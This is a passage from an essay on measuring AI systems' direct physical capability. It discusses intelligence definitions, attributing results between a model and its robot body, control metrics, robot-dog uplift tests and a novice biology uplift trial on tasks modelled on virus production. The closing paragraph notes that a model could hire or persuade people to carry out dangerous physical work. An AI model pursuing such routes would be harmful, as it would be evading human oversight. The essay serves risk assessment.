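Yudkowsky first answered that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in any one domain. Hanson also thought dividing the bits by resources made little sense, and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "very naive". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing operations and another 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but one mind may still be much better designed. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one mind above another if it does better with the same resources. He also didn't want to call something highly intelligent if it couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted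 to, and had hands".

Giving every model the same hands is a sensible way to compare models. But Yudkowsky had reason to remove the effect of wealth because he was trying to define intelligence. Someone measuring capability has less reason to, because a rich agent can do more than a poor one. For the direct physical route, an assessor should include the equipment the system already has but exclude money it could spend during a test, because spending money works through human infrastructure.

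### How much of the result belongs to the model

Hanson's production function also shows why a model may not have a score of its own. Suppose two models each try to assemble watches with two different arms, and succeed this often:

| | Clumsy arm | Precise arm |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 10% |
| Stronger model | 6% | 80% |

Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one adds 1 percentage point with the clumsy arm and 70 with the precise arm. A tester who had only the clumsy arm would conclude the two models were about equally good.

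The Shapley value is game theory's standard way to divide a joint gain like this. It averages what each improvement adds over the orders in which we could make them. Upgrading the model adds 1 point if we do it first and 70 if we do it second, for an average of 35.5. Upgrading the arm adds 5 or 74, for an average of 39.5. The two shares add up to the full gain of 75 points. However, they apply only to these two arms, and a third arm could give the model a very different share, so publishing the whole table is more informative.

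### Capability, generality and control

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, try to separate properties that a single intelligence score mixes together. They use a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps, and some cells are pits it can't escape. They define a task's difficulty as 1 minus the success rate of an agent that moves at random, then plot how often the tested agent succeeds at each difficulty.

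Capability is the area under that curve. Generality depends on how steeply the curve falls. An agent that always succeeds up to a difficulty of 0.5 and never above it has a capability of 0.5. An agent that succeeds half the time at every difficulty has the same capability but is less general, because it fails at many easy tasks.

Control is how predictable the agent's path is on tasks where it usually succeeds. It equals the largest possible uncertainty about which cells the agent will visit, minus the actual uncertainty. On a grid of 16 cells, the maximum is 4 bits. An agent that divides its time equally among four cells leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so its control is 2 bits. An agent that divides its time equally among eight cells has 1 bit of control. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control makes an agent safer on the grid, since it strays into pits less often. They add that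 this depends on the agent's aims, because deliberate action towards a harmful goal is not reassuring.

This definition of difficulty partly separates a controller from its body. A faster body helps the random agent too, so every task counts as easier and much of the improvement cancels out. That is useful for comparing models, but a measure of what the whole system can do should count a faster body in full.

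Burden and Hernández-Orallo also discuss control in the everyday sense of power over the surroundings, and point out that gaining it gives a system new possible actions, which can raise its capability. For example, a robot that works out how to open a locked tool cupboard has more tools to use, so an assessor who tests it only with the tools it started with will underestimate it.

### What a system adds to a person

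Another approach measures how much a system adds to what a person can do, which one proposal calls effectiveness. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything they could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster. This definition gives a partial ranking, and it doesn't require deciding how much of the work the model does.

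This measure would rate a dangerous system as ineffective if the system competently pursued a single destructive goal whatever its user asked for, because it would add nothing to the user's abilities. The measured benefit can also disappear after a discovery. If a system finds a better way to make an alloy and everyone learns the method, people without the system can use that method too.

Evaluators usually call the added ability "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. The standard way to measure it is to randomly assign people to work with or without a model.

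Anthropic did this on a small scale with its robot dogs in August 2025, in an experiment that Ilie and colleagues describe. It randomly divided eight employees into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had one day to connect to its dog's sensors, write a program to steer the dog, and make the dog fetch a beach ball on its own. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball without human control.

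Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison was imperfect. The organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after watching it struggle to connect. All the participants normally used Claude every day, so working without it may have slowed that team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

Claude Opus 4.7 beat both teams' times on its own in 2026 with the same kind of robot dog, so a better controller made most of the difference. But Ilie and colleagues tested only three runs, and Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the ball back to the start. People could do this with a handheld controller, and a researcher with more robotics experience programmed the dog to do it, so the dog's body was good enough and the model fell short.

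### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical work tested people rather than robots. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA, that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

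The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with some individual steps. In cell culture, 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the stage with AI than without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

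So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the core tasks. The models are now more than a year old. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could have set one up with AI's help.

These trials measure a model together with its user's ability to use it. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), warns that such trials may therefore understate what the model can do. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photo of their work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found the same problem in work done on computers. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the models often did even better alone.

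A model can't do laboratory work alone unless it has a robotic laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites earlier demonstrations in which systems driven by language models planned and carried out physical experiments on their own. These demonstrations show that such systems are possible, but not how much they can do. A useful next experiment would give one model the same tasks with a robotic laboratory, with novices and with trained technicians. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison like this, so we can't tell how much of the novices' failure came from their laboratory technique and how much from the models' advice.

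### What counts as acting directly

A robot arm acts directly on matter, but a factory made it, a company bought it and the public grid powers it. A measure of direct physical capability therefore has to specify which uses of human infrastructure it allows. If it allows none, no present robot has any direct physical capability, and if it allows all of them, a model that orders a finished watch online and has a robot open the parcel counts as having made a watch directly.

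A workable rule is to assess only what happens after the test starts. The assessor gives the system a fixed list of equipment and materials, a fixed supply of electricity and a deadline, and forbids buying anything, asking people for skilled help or using outside networks. The list can include things people made and sold earlier, because every system starts with the same ones. A new tool that the system makes from the materials counts towards its capability, but the assessor should record ordering the tool as working through infrastructure.

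A similar rule should apply to human helpers. In the 2026 robot dog test, a researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. Someone who knew nothing about robots could probably have done the same, so it is reasonable to treat the researcher as part of the equipment. In the laboratory trial, people with access to the same models got very different results, which suggests that their skill mattered. Their work therefore belongs to the human route, and a measure of direct action should leave it out.

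The choice of equipment still affects the ranking. A robot can easily set a forest alight with a match, but without one it has to know how to make a flame from a battery and steel wool. An assessor could publish results for several standard equipment lists, such as a bench with one arm, a machine workshop and an automated laboratory. This would also show which systems make good use of better equipment. Somebody would have to choose the lists, though, just as somebody has to choose a goal family.

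Starting equipment matters less over long periods if a system can build more of it. Binder estimates a doubling time of sixteen days, so starting with a thousand times as much equipment would save only about ten doublings, or 160 days, assuming the smaller stock is enough to start reproducing itself. What a system knows how to build would therefore matter far more than its starting equipment if the task were to take a star apart. Equipment matters much more for an immediate task such as lifting a ball this afternoon, which depends almost entirely on whether the system has an arm.

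A low score under these rules doesn't mean that a system is harmless. A model with no robot might still hire a contractor or persuade a technician to do the work, and a pathogen would be just as dangerous if a person made it. A risk assessor should therefore also test the human and infrastructure routes, and run at least one test in which the system can combine all three routes.
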